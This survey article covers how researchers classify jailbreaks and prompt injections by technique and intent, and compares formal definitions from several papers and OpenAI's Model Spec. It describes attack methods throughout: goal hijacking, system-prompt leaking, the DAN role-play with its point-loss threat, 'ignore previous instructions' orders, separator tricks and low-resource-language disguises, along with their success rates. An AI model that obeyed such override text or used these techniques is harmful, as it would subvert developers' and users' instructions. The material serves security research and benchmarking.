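# Classifying jailbreaks by linguistic technique and attacker intent, and defining them formally

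## Background: how language models receive instructions and refuse requests

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, one word or part of a word at a time. The companies that build these models train them to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Since 2022, many people have looked for wordings that get around that training. An attack is text that someone writes to make a model act against its rules or instructions. It can be a jailbreak, which targets the model's safety training, a prompt injection, which overrides the instructions of an application or its user, or both.

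Researchers sort attacks by technique, meaning how the attacker builds the text, and by intent, meaning what the attacker wants. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) described this two-way scheme most clearly in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, where they also proposed a formal definition of the attacks, all of which they call jailbreaks.

### One stream of text

A company building a translation assistant on a language model might write developer instructions telling the model to translate English sentences into Spanish. The company's software puts these instructions before whatever a user types. Rao and colleagues, who use the same example, call the instructions the prompt, *p*, and the rest of the text the input, *x*. The model receives *p.x*, which means *p* followed by *x*. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) built such a translator on GPT-3, an early OpenAI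 model, and it translated an example sentence into good enough Spanish.

A user might then type an order to skip the translation and print a silly phrase. The order is an English sentence like any other, so the assistant should translate it. If the assistant prints the silly phrase instead, the attack has worked. Rao and colleagues' paper gives a less obvious example, in which the user asks for the word "Hello" in Hindi, while the developer instructions call for translating that whole request into Spanish. If the output is in Hindi, the attack has succeeded, even if the Hindi is wrong.

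Chat systems now combine text from more sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system (OpenAI itself), developer, user, assistant (the model's earlier replies) or tool (the output of a program, such as a web page the model has fetched). Software converts the messages into tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model processes them. Users generally see only part of the list and may not know that developer instructions exist.

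*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a systematic review of prompt injection, divides a model's input into three parts: the system prompt, the user's message, and data such as retrieved documents. Any run of tokens in these parts can in principle affect what the model does next. A user can therefore paste in a letter and ask for a reply in the same tone, but a sentence hidden in the letter can also change the reply.

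OpenAI ranks instructions by role, with its own rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some. In one of the document's examples, a customer tells a car-sales assistant to ignore previous instructions and sell a car for a dollar, and the assistant should decline. OpenAI keeps changing the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision in August 2026. Other companies publish similar rankings, but Damianakis and Psounis note that these do not form a standard. Vendors differ, for instance, on how much weight to give the model's own earlier replies.

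Models learn this ranking imperfectly in training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how the tags that mark each role affect a model's internal activity. The researchers trained a simple classifier on that activity to recognise which tag surrounded a passage. They used the same web texts under every tag, so the classifier could learn nothing from style. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, and 83% with all the tags removed. The score was still 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which showed that style had outweighed the tags. The gardening test was a case study of one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but text in a user's style under a tool tag gave a similar result in other models.

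Willison compared the weakness to SQL injection, a flaw in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs any commands in the text. Programmers fixed that flaw by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for the same fix in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

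### Safety training and refusal

A model first learns from a very large body of text, and at that stage it will continue almost any text it is given. Developers then train it further to be helpful and to avoid harm. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) names reinforcement learning from human feedback as the method that OpenAI and others adopted. In this method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Many companies also add separate filters that scan the model's inputs and outputs.

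A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Sometimes the model can decline part of a request and help with the rest, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. In one *Model Spec* example, a user asks a library assistant for the full text of a children's book. The assistant withholds the text for copyright reasons and offers a summary.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. For example, a recipe assistant that refuses to discuss sports results is following its developer's instructions, while a model that refuses to help make a bomb is following a hard rule that applies regardless of those instructions.

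In 2023, Shen and colleagues measured how well this training worked. They asked six models questions from 13 forbidden areas, including malware and hate speech. Dolly, an early open model, complied about 86% of the time even without a jailbreak. Models trained with human feedback resisted the plain questions, but resisted much less when a jailbreak was added. Three external filters lowered the jailbreaks' success rate by only about nine, three and two percentage points.

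The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models (2025)* offers one explanation. Safety training covers a narrower range of situations than the first round of training, so a model keeps abilities that safety training never touched. For example, it may have learned an unusual way of spelling words but never been trained to refuse requests spelled that way.

### Early attacks and their names

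Preamble, a security company, reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before it had a name, and made the report public that September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). By then others had found it. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, under instructions to translate English into French, printed "Haha pwned!!" because the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so. Goodside then added a warning to the developer instructions that the text might contain tricks, but the model still printed the phrase. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September.

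Willison also showed that a user could make the translator print its developer instructions. Within days, users publicly did the same to a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup had released to answer posts about remote work. They also got it to repeat nonsense words.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tested these tricks experimentally and divided them by aim. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the application's task with another, such as printing a chosen phrase. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal its developer instructions. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and built attacks from interchangeable parts: an order to disregard the task, a row of characters to separate that order from the text before it, and a target phrase. They changed one part at a time to see what each contributed.

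Perez and Ribeiro tested attacks on text-davinci-002, then a recent version of GPT-3. Hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time in their main setting, and the best leaking attack succeeded 23.6% of the time. Hijacking success depended on the separator, rising from 43.6% with none to 58.6% with ten characters. It also depended on the phrase the attack tried to make the model print, at 70% for a harmless phrase and 49.3% for a violent one. On text-ada-001, the smallest model they tried, hijacking succeeded only 13.8% of the time, and they concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable. However, hijacking succeeded less often on text-curie-001 than on the smaller text-babbage-001, and 35 applications are too few to settle small differences.

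Later work kept this division, as in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks (2023)*, which sorts the aims of prompt injection into the same two categories. Leaking has also continued since GPT-3. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets (2026)* reports as its main result that eight in ten LLMs leak secrets from their system prompts.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and attention moved to its refusals. That December, a 22-year-old student posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who had no rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that within days some users found the prompt no longer worked and suspected OpenAI of blocking it. They reworded it until it worked again and numbered the new versions. DAN 5.0, in February 2023, added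 a game in which ChatGPT lost points for stepping out of character and would "cease to exist" at zero.

The same article describes how a startup founder got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to disclose its confidential instructions and its internal name, Sydney. The Washington Post called DAN a jailbreak and the Bing case a prompt injection, but Rao and colleagues report that people on social media had already begun to use "jailbreak" for both.

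Sharing such texts became a popular hobby. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, from 803 user accounts. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt.

### Measuring attacks and sorting them

Perez and Ribeiro's percentages are attack success rates, the field's basic measure. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for a target phrase, or another model.

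The usual measure is the percentage of a fixed list of test prompts that led to a harmful response. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* objects to this because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. It favors the probability *p* that a given attack works on a single attempt. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/*p* of them on average, which is 50 when *p* = 0.02. The chance of at least one success within 50 attempts is only about 64%, and reaching 95% takes about 149 attempts.

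A success rate averaged over many applications can hide how much they differ. If prompt leaking succeeds 23.6% of the time, about a quarter of the applications may leak on every attempt while the others never do. Or every application may leak on about a quarter of attempts, in which case an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get the prompts from all of them.

The average also depends on which attacks are in the test. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that an attacker choosing 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^250 possible texts, so testers can only try a sample. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that even a large set of attacks found by a red team, the testers who play the attacker, may be one attack repeated. If testers sort their attacks by technique, they can give each technique a fair share of the test.

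People who train detectors and safer models have the same need. Zorz also reported that training on more prompt injections had left agents easier to hijack. Older evidence suggests that defences can fail by catching particular wordings and missing close variants. After an update to ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. A developer who knows which techniques the training data lacks can at least look for examples.

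Incident reports need categories for a different reason, which is to let people count attacks by technique and intent. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, still ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications, although there have been few incidents, according to the headline of Coker (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, files the Post's story about DAN under a heading about users bypassing ChatGPT's content filters "with ease". Headings like that are too general for anyone to count role-play attacks or find out what the users wanted.

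Results are hard to compare because every group uses its own labels for attacks. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found no standard set of categories. Some datasets only mark each text as an attack or not, while others describe techniques in free text. When two detectors score differently on two datasets, the difference may come from the detectors or from the mix of attacks in each dataset.

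Jailbreaks can be classified by how the attacker built the text or by what the attacker wants. Rao and colleagues treat technique and intent as independent, because attackers can use the same technique for different intents and different techniques for the same intent. They group techniques by five levels of language, from spelling to use in context. For example, a user who wants the translation assistant to produce the silly phrase can order it directly, disguise the order with odd spelling, or place it in a story. A user who wants the developer instructions can use the same three techniques.

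Perez and Ribeiro's results suggest roughly how much the attacker's aim and wording each matter. A plain order to ignore the task and print a target phrase succeeded in 43.6% of attempts, but a similar order to print the developer's instructions succeeded in only 2.9%. Rewording the order to print the instructions as a spell-checking task raised its success rate to 12.1%, and a small further change in wording raised it to 23.6%.

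## What counts as a jailbreak, and how it differs from prompt injection

Before classifying attacks, researchers have to decide which texts count as attacks. Their definitions differ on whose rules a text must break, whether its writer must intend harm, and whether a failed attempt counts.

### Three definitions

Rao and colleagues define an attack as the "malicious and deliberate misalignment" of a model, where misalignment means not following the developers' intent. They define a jailbreak as giving the model malicious text to misalign it. Rao and colleagues treat everything outside the developer instructions as input, so anyone can supply this text.

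The developers' rules are the ones that matter here, but Rao and colleagues do not distinguish the company that trained the model from the company that built an application on it. "The developers" has to cover both, because the application's builder sets the task in their translation example, while their other examples include requests for help making a bomb, which the model's maker forbids.

Rao and colleagues are less clear about whether a failed attempt counts as an attack. They treat giving the model malicious text as a jailbreak, whether or not it works, but an attack as the resulting misalignment, which happens only if the text works. They later count an attack as successful if the attacker gets the intended result or the model misbehaves in some other way, for example by falling silent when the attacker wanted its developer instructions. If the output still matches the developers'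 goals, they say the attack has failed, but they still call it an attack.

Damianakis and Psounis identify a jailbreak by its target and an injection by how it works. In their definitions, a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content that the model learned to refuse. An injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user, because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, since it breaks only the application's rules. The "grandma" exploit, a role-play in which the model speaks as the user's grandmother, is a jailbreak but not an injection if the model has no developer instructions to override.

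Their definitions involve an attacker with an objective but do not mention malice. Failed attempts count. Their collection of more than 440,000 injections includes every distinct entry to some public competitions, and in two of these only about 2% of entries achieved the attacker's objective.

MLCommons, an industry association that publishes AI benchmarks, has a narrower definition. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, describe a jailbreak as a prompt that a user writes to get around safety constraints and obtain behaviour the model would otherwise withhold. The prompt must be used at inference time, while the model is answering, rather than during training. The writer must intend to get around the constraints but need not mean harm, so a curious user can write a jailbreak. Elsewhere they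 describe jailbreaks as attacks that "induce" unsafe behaviour, which suggests that only successful attempts count, although a benchmark also has to include failed attempts or every success rate would be 100%.

They took this definition from Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, which introduced an earlier version of the benchmark. Goel and colleagues started from a draft update to ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology. The draft describes jailbreaking as a user's prompt injection that gets a system to do something its developers did not intend. This description is close to Rao and colleagues' definition and would cover a translation assistant that prints a silly phrase. Goel and colleagues narrowed the term to attacks on safety constraints, which excludes that case.

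### The ranking of instructions by authority

An injection overrides an instruction that should have taken priority, so Damianakis and Psounis need a ranking of instructions to identify an injection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the most detailed public ranking. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority and a category for text with no authority.

| Level | What belongs to it | What can override it |
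|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, mostly prohibitions | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's rules that can vary with the product or the user's age | Root rules, and OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | Instructions from the application's builder | Root and system rules |
| User | Requests from the person using the application | Root, system and developer instructions |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults, such as avoiding swearing | Developers and users, even by implication |
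| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's earlier replies | The model should treat this text as information, unless a higher instruction gives it authority |

Users may therefore change some rules. Asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing, so the request is not an attack. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence, so a user changing their mind is not prompt injection.

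OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version reorganises the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic's constitution for the Claude models distinguishes three parties the models serve: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users.

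Damianakis and Psounis combine several vendors' documents into one ranking, with the model maker's hard rules and safety training at the top. Jailbreaks target the top tier, and injections violate the ranking somewhere below that tier. A single text can do both. If a user's prompt gets the translation assistant to stop translating and write something the model should refuse to write for anyone, it has overridden the developer and defeated the safety training.

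The boundary is only as clear as the ranking, and a text's rank can depend on how it reaches the model. In the combined ranking, a tool description has high authority if the developer supplies it, but none if it arrives through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The same sentence could therefore be a legitimate instruction when the developer supplies it and an injection when it arrives through the protocol.

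### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. In an indirect injection, a third party puts it in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. The wording can be identical, and Damianakis and Psounis treat the difference as a matter of delivery. The two also differ in whose instructions the attacker overrides. A user who injects text is usually working against the developer, while someone who hides text in a web page is often working against the user.

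Outside text often contains instructions that the model ought to follow. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to follow an online recipe that says to bake at 350°F. Earlier definitions counted any instruction in outside data as an injection, which would make the oven temperature an attack. Under Siu and colleagues' definition, the instruction must come from a source that the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action must fail to serve the user's task. The recipe meets only the first condition, while an email that tells a summarising assistant to send customer data to a stranger meets both.

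Another of their examples shows a gap in this test. An assistant is ordering ingredients for dinner, and the recipe site contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues call this a security violation, because only the user should choose the card. But they also say that paying with the card serves the shopping task, so the second condition fails and the case is not an injection by their own definition. Their general formula for a secure action has the same gap, because it accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. An attacker who helps with the task while steering how the assistant does it can pass the test.

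### Is every jailbreak an injection?

Maple et al. and Goel et al. call jailbreaking a special case of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis disagree, writing that "neither contains the other". They differ mostly over what "injection" means. Under the draft standard that Goel et al. quote, an injection can circumvent any limit that the designers built into a system, including the model's safety training, so every jailbreak is an injection. For Damianakis and Psounis, an injection must override an instruction from an application or a user, and when someone jailbreaks a model by querying it directly, there may be no such instruction.

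Siu and colleagues distinguish direct injections from jailbreaks by what the user requests. In a direct injection, the request conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction but would be acceptable in another setting, whereas a jailbreak involves a request that the model should refuse in every setting. In their example of an injection, a customer tells a service assistant to ignore its instructions and explain the company's pricing algorithm, which an internal auditor might be entitled to know. Asking for instructions for making a biological weapon is a jailbreak because no one is entitled to them. They conclude that a model secure against jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to direct injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that both attacks come from an authenticated user, while indirect injection does not.

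In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), injection and jailbreaking are two steps of one attack. Injection gets the attacker's instructions into the text the model reads. Jailbreaking then gets the model past a safety rule that would have stopped it from acting on them. A hidden instruction on a web page that asks for forbidden content fits this description, and Damianakis and Psounis would count it as both an injection and a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues would not call it a jailbreak, because the user did not write it, and their benchmark excludes indirect injection.

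*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often conflate jailbreaks with prompt injections. The choice of definition affects which texts go into a dataset. Damianakis and Psounis left out collections of harmful requests that came with no application instructions, while someone who treats every jailbreak as an injection would include them. They also applied their boundary to whole datasets instead of single texts, so some jailbreaks remained. For example, they kept Agent-SafetyBench, though they classify 20 of the 24 templates it contributed as jailbreaks aimed at safety training.

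### Hard cases

The table classifies each case by the wording of four definitions. The papers discuss only some of these cases. In the second, third and fifth cases, the model has no developer instructions. Rao and colleagues use "jailbreak" for every attack, so their column has no injections.

| Case | Rao and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis | Maple and colleagues | Siu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
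| An attacker makes an English-to-Spanish assistant answer in Hindi | Jailbreak | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| A user wraps a forbidden request in a role-play | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Both | Jailbreak |
| A user makes a forbidden request plainly, and the model answers | Jailbreak, if malicious | Unclear | Neither | Jailbreak |
| A user breaks a developer's rule by accident | No attack | Neither | Neither | Unclear |
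| A tester with permission uses a role-play to seek forbidden content | Unclear | Jailbreak | Both | Jailbreak |
| A developer's own instructions call for forbidden content | No attack | Jailbreak | Neither | Neither |

A request for an answer in Hindi is harmless, and no model maker trains a model to refuse it. An assistant that complies has only departed from its developer's task. Rao and colleagues call this a jailbreak because they measure every departure against the developers' intent, while the other three definitions reserve the word for violations of safety rules. A count of jailbreaks under their definition will therefore mix answers in the wrong language and silly phrases with dangerous instructions, unless it also records what the attacker wanted.

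All four definitions count the role-play with no developer instructions as a jailbreak. Rao and colleagues' definition needs some stretching, because it describes an application with developer instructions, but it fits if the model's maker counts as a developer. The definitions disagree only over whether the role-play is also an injection, which depends on whether an injection needs an existing instruction to override.

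Definitions differ on whether a plainly worded forbidden request counts as a jailbreak. Siu and colleagues define a jailbreak by what the user wants, so a forbidden request counts however it is worded. Their biological weapon example is a plain request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) instead defines a jailbreak as a harmful request wrapped in framing, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. The model refuses the plain request but answers the framed version, and the paper's training method teaches it to refuse both. If the model also answers the plain request, the framing has made no difference.

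Damianakis and Psounis's definition does not settle whether a plain request for content the model learned to refuse counts as a jailbreak, because it is not obvious that merely asking attacks the safety training. The definition is also hard to apply if the training missed the topic altogether, since the developer may forbid an answer that the model never learned to refuse. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its published rules.

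The choice has a large effect on measured results. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 plain harmful requests to eight open models, then sent the same requests rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the rewritten ones. They treat the first figure as a baseline of ordinary safety failures and report the difference, 7.57 percentage points, as the effect of the jailbreaks. Counting every unsafe response to a rewritten request as a successful jailbreak would give 18.65%, although the plain requests alone produced more than half that rate.

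The models also varied widely around the average. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the rewritten requests than to the plain ones. They may have refused because the rewritten text resembled a jailbreak, or failed to understand it. The automated judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, so both percentages may be too high.

Suppose a user mistakes the translation assistant for a general translator and innocently asks for "Hello" in Hindi. The text and the output are the same as in the first case, but Rao and colleagues would count only the first case as a jailbreak, and nobody could tell the two apart from the conversation alone. Damianakis and Psounis also assume an attacker in their definition, but their annotators label each text without guessing the writer's intent, so they would label the innocent request as an injection if it were in their collection.

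The verdict under Siu and colleagues' definition depends on whether one uses its wording or its formula. In their wording, the user explicitly asks the model to put the user's commands above the system's, which the innocent user does not do. Their formula depends only on whether the model's actions still serve the developer's objective, and an answer in Hindi does not. The formula would be more useful to a developer who wants to catch every broken rule, but an incident report based on it would list confused customers as attackers.

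Companies pay people to attack their models, and these testers mean no harm. Rao and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak requires malice, so read strictly, it excludes everything that testers write. It would also exclude the 3,700 prompts that Rao and colleagues built for their own experiments and call jailbreaks. They seem to use "malicious" to describe the kind of text, not the sender's state of mind. Maple and colleagues avoid the problem because their definition requires only an intention to get around safety constraints, which a tester has.

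Under Siu and colleagues' definitions, permission can make a direct injection a legitimate request, as with the auditor who asks about pricing, but it cannot legitimize a jailbreak, because they define forbidden requests as those the model should refuse in every context. OpenAI's ranking has the same effect, since neither a developer nor a user can override a root rule. A tester may be authorized to send a forbidden request, but the model should still refuse it.

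A developer might write instructions telling an assistant to help its users commit fraud. Under Rao and colleagues' definition, this cannot be a jailbreak, because the model is doing what its developer intended. The harmful text is also part of the developer instructions, and Rao and colleagues look for attacks only in the input. They mention that several developers may build on one another's instructions, but treat all of that text as developer instructions.

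The case is clearer under the authority ranking. The model should refuse because the fraud instructions conflict with the model maker's hard rules, which outrank any developer. For Damianakis and Psounis, the developer has attempted a jailbreak, not an injection, because they place injected text in the user's message or in the data that the model reads. Maple and colleagues' definition excludes the case because it requires a user to write the prompt, and Siu and colleagues likewise derive the forbidden objective from the user's request.

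Restricting the term "jailbreak" to attacks by users is hard to defend when one person can be both user and developer. OpenAI notes that some of its customers are both, and that a model cannot tell whether a separate user exists. Maple and colleagues would call a harmful instruction a jailbreak if it appeared in the user's message, but not if the same person put the same words in the developer instructions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new *Model Spec* lists harmful instructions from users or developers as one risk and manipulation by third parties as another.

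## Formal definitions of a jailbreak

A formal definition of a jailbreak assigns symbols to the model, its input text and its output, and states how they must be related for an attack to succeed. Of four such definitions, one starts from the developer's task, another from a request that the model refuses, a third from a pair of competing tasks, and the fourth from the attacker's objective.

### A shift away from the developer's task

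Rao and colleagues start with an application that uses a model *M* to do a task *T*, such as translating English into Spanish. As before, *p.x* is the developer instructions followed by the input. When the model does its task, it produces the aligned output:

*y_T* = *M*(*p.x*)

An attacker supplies a malicious input, *x_m*, so that the model does some other task, *T*′:

*y_T′* = *M*(*p.x_m*)

In the translation example, *x_m* is the request for "Hello" in Hindi. The aligned output *y_T* is a Spanish translation of the whole request, and *y_T′* is any sentence in Hindi. Rao and colleagues note that the second task, *T*′, may not be a well-defined malicious task, so the definition also covers an assistant that produces nonsense or no output.

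Both equations have the same form, so they cannot show which outputs are aligned. The subscript on *y* records that verdict, and someone has to reach it by other means. For this Rao and colleagues propose a property test:

*P*(*y*, *p.x*, *T*) = "the output *y*, generated from *p.x*, follows task *T*"

If the statement is false, the attack has succeeded. For translation, the test is a program that identifies the language of the output, so Spanish passes and Hindi fails. For summaries, the program checks that the output has fewer words than the input. These checks are much weaker than the statement itself. If a user orders the assistant to print a Spanish phrase, the output passes even though the assistant has translated nothing.

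They also define a stricter intent test, which counts an attack as successful only if the new task *T*′ matches the attacker's malicious intent, *I_m*. Suppose the attacker wants a greeting in Hindi and the assistant gives one in French. The property test counts this as a successful attack, because the output is not in Spanish, but the intent test does not.

The appendix to their paper defines the intent test differently:

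*I*(*p.x*, *T*′) = "the text *p.x* carries an intent similar to that of *T*′"

Unlike the first version, which detects results, this version examines only the input and so detects attempts. It would flag the request for Hindi even if the assistant translated that request into Spanish. Rao and colleagues consider intent too hard to detect directly, so their programs instead check whether the output is empty or contains either the attacker's target phrase or five consecutive words of the prompt.

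### A disguised request

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, start with a harmful request, *P_harm*, that a safety-trained model *M_a* would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation *τ*, a function that turns one prompt into another. (Xu and colleagues write it as a script T, which is easy to confuse with Rao and colleagues' task.) The definition then has three steps:

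1. The attacker builds the jailbreak prompt, *P_j* = *τ*(*P_harm*).
2. The model responds to it, *R_t* = *M_a*(*P_j*).
3. The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(*R_t*, *P_harm*) = true.

The judge compares the response with the original request and never receives the disguised one. Xu and colleagues explain that the transformation may change the wording so much that the disguised text no longer shows what the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might turn a forbidden request into an instruction to write a scene where two characters discuss the topic. A harmless scene would fulfill that instruction but give the attacker nothing useful, and the judge can only recognize this failure by comparing the scene with the original request.

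In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to Vicuna, an open model. In 31 of the 50 final responses, the model translated the request back into English instead of answering it. It apparently took translation to be the task, and a judge who saw only the foreign text might do the same.

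Xu and colleagues break their own rule later in the paper, where their formula for the attack success rate uses Judge(*R*, *P_j*), which gives the judge the disguised prompt. This is probably a slip, but anyone who implemented the formula as printed would measure something else.

The translation example does not fit this definition, because no model refuses to say "Hello" in Hindi. It fits if we replace "refuses" with "does not do". Given a plain request for "Hello" in Hindi, a well-behaved assistant translates the request into Spanish. The attacker then rewrites the request, perhaps by claiming that the developer has changed the target language, and the judge checks whether the output is a Hindi greeting.

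The phrase "would normally be refused" is more problematic because models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and none succeeded in their main test. When they sent each request 100 times, every request succeeded at least once according to a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but only half did according to a stricter judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Whether a model "normally" refuses a request therefore depends on how many times the request is sent and how the answers are judged.

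*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not requiring a refusal. It also defines a jailbreak attack as a transformation of a harmful prompt, but it allows the identity transformation, which leaves the prompt unchanged. A plain request is then the simplest attack, and testers can compare every disguised version with it. The definition also covers attacks that change only the model's settings, such as how randomly it chooses words.

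### One task in place of another

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define prompt injection in terms of two competing tasks. The target task *t*, which the user wants done, consists of an instruction *s^t* and data *x^t*. The injected task *e*, which the attacker wants done, consists of an instruction *s^e* and data *x^e*. Without an attack, the model *f* returns *f*(*s^t* ⊕ *x^t*), where ⊕ joins two pieces of text.

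The attacker cannot change the target instruction but can change the data. An attack *A* combines the original data with the injected task to make compromised data:

*x̃* = *A*(*x^t*, *s^e*, *x^e*)

Liu and colleagues define a prompt injection as a change to the data that makes the application accomplish the injected task instead of the target task. The model then receives *s^t* ⊕ *x̃*. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) still describes the pairing of a target task with an injected task as a common abstraction for building and testing attacks.

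Suppose someone uses a translation assistant on a web page. The target instruction is to translate into Spanish, and the target data is the text of the page. An attacker who controls the page injects the instruction "print" and the silly phrase as data. In the Hindi example, the injected instruction is to translate into Hindi and the injected data is the word "Hello". That example fits slightly awkwardly, because the user is the attacker and there was no innocent text to change. Liu and colleagues assume that the user is the victim and treat attacks by users as a separate scenario.

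They measure success in two ways. The attack success value compares the model's output under attack with the correct answer to the injected task. The matching rate compares it with *f*(*s^e* ⊕ *x^e*), the model's answer when given the injected task directly. If the assistant responds with bad Hindi, the attack fails on the first measure but can still succeed on the second, provided the model makes the same mistake when asked directly.

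The two measures gave different results in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which tested every pairing of seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, on ten models. The strongest attack averaged 0.62 on the attack success value and 0.78 on the matching rate. Part of the gap comes from tasks that the models do badly even without an attack. GPT-4's summaries scored 0.41 on word overlap with a reference summary when there was no attack, and its injected summaries scored between 0.38 and 0.42. GPT-4 therefore did the injected task about as well as it normally does, but someone who saw only the scores under attack might think the attack had mostly failed.

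Both measures fail when the two tasks have the same answer. Liu and colleagues' main example is a hiring assistant that reads a résumé and answers whether the applicant has three years' experience with a piece of software. An applicant adds an instruction to print "yes". If the applicant has the experience, "yes" is also the correct answer, and the output doesn't reveal which task the model did. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by choosing examples where the two answers differed.

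The words "instead of the target task" also exclude some attacks. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) examines injections in which the attacker wants the model to do most of the user's task correctly. For example, the translation assistant might translate a whole page correctly except for one price, which is all the attacker wanted to change. To cover such cases, the paper specifies which conditions make up the violation for each attack and ignores the rest of the output. Liu and colleagues' description of the attacker's goals allows for a small change to a correct answer, so their formal definition is narrower than the threat they describe.

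The pair of tasks provides a simple way to separate injections from jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the model refuses the target task because it is unsafe, and the attacker rewords the prompt to get that same task done. In an injection, the attacker gets a different task done, which may be safe or unsafe.

### The text most likely to succeed

Damianakis and Psounis built PIAtlas, a classification of prompt injections, on a definition that includes probability. The model receives a context *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is the outside data. The attacker writes a text *x* and places it in *u* or *d*. The text is *k* tokens long, and each token comes from the vocabulary *V*, so *V^k* is the set of all possible texts of that length. The model's response is *R*, and the attacker's objective is *O*. The attacker seeks:

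sup over *x* in *V^k* of Pr[JUDGE(*R*, *O*) = True]

The model may answer differently each time, so Pr is the probability that the judge accepts its response as meeting the objective. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of these probabilities exceeds. There are finitely many texts of a fixed length, so at least one reaches the supremum, but there are too many to test them all.

For the translation assistant, *s* is the instruction to translate into Spanish, *d* is empty, and *O* is to make the assistant print the silly phrase. Suppose a polite request never works, an order to ignore the task works 2% of the time, and an order inside a story works 40% of the time. If no other text does better, the supremum is 0.4. This number measures the assistant's vulnerability to the best attack, but it does not identify which of the three texts are injections. Damianakis and Psounis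 leave that to their definition in words.

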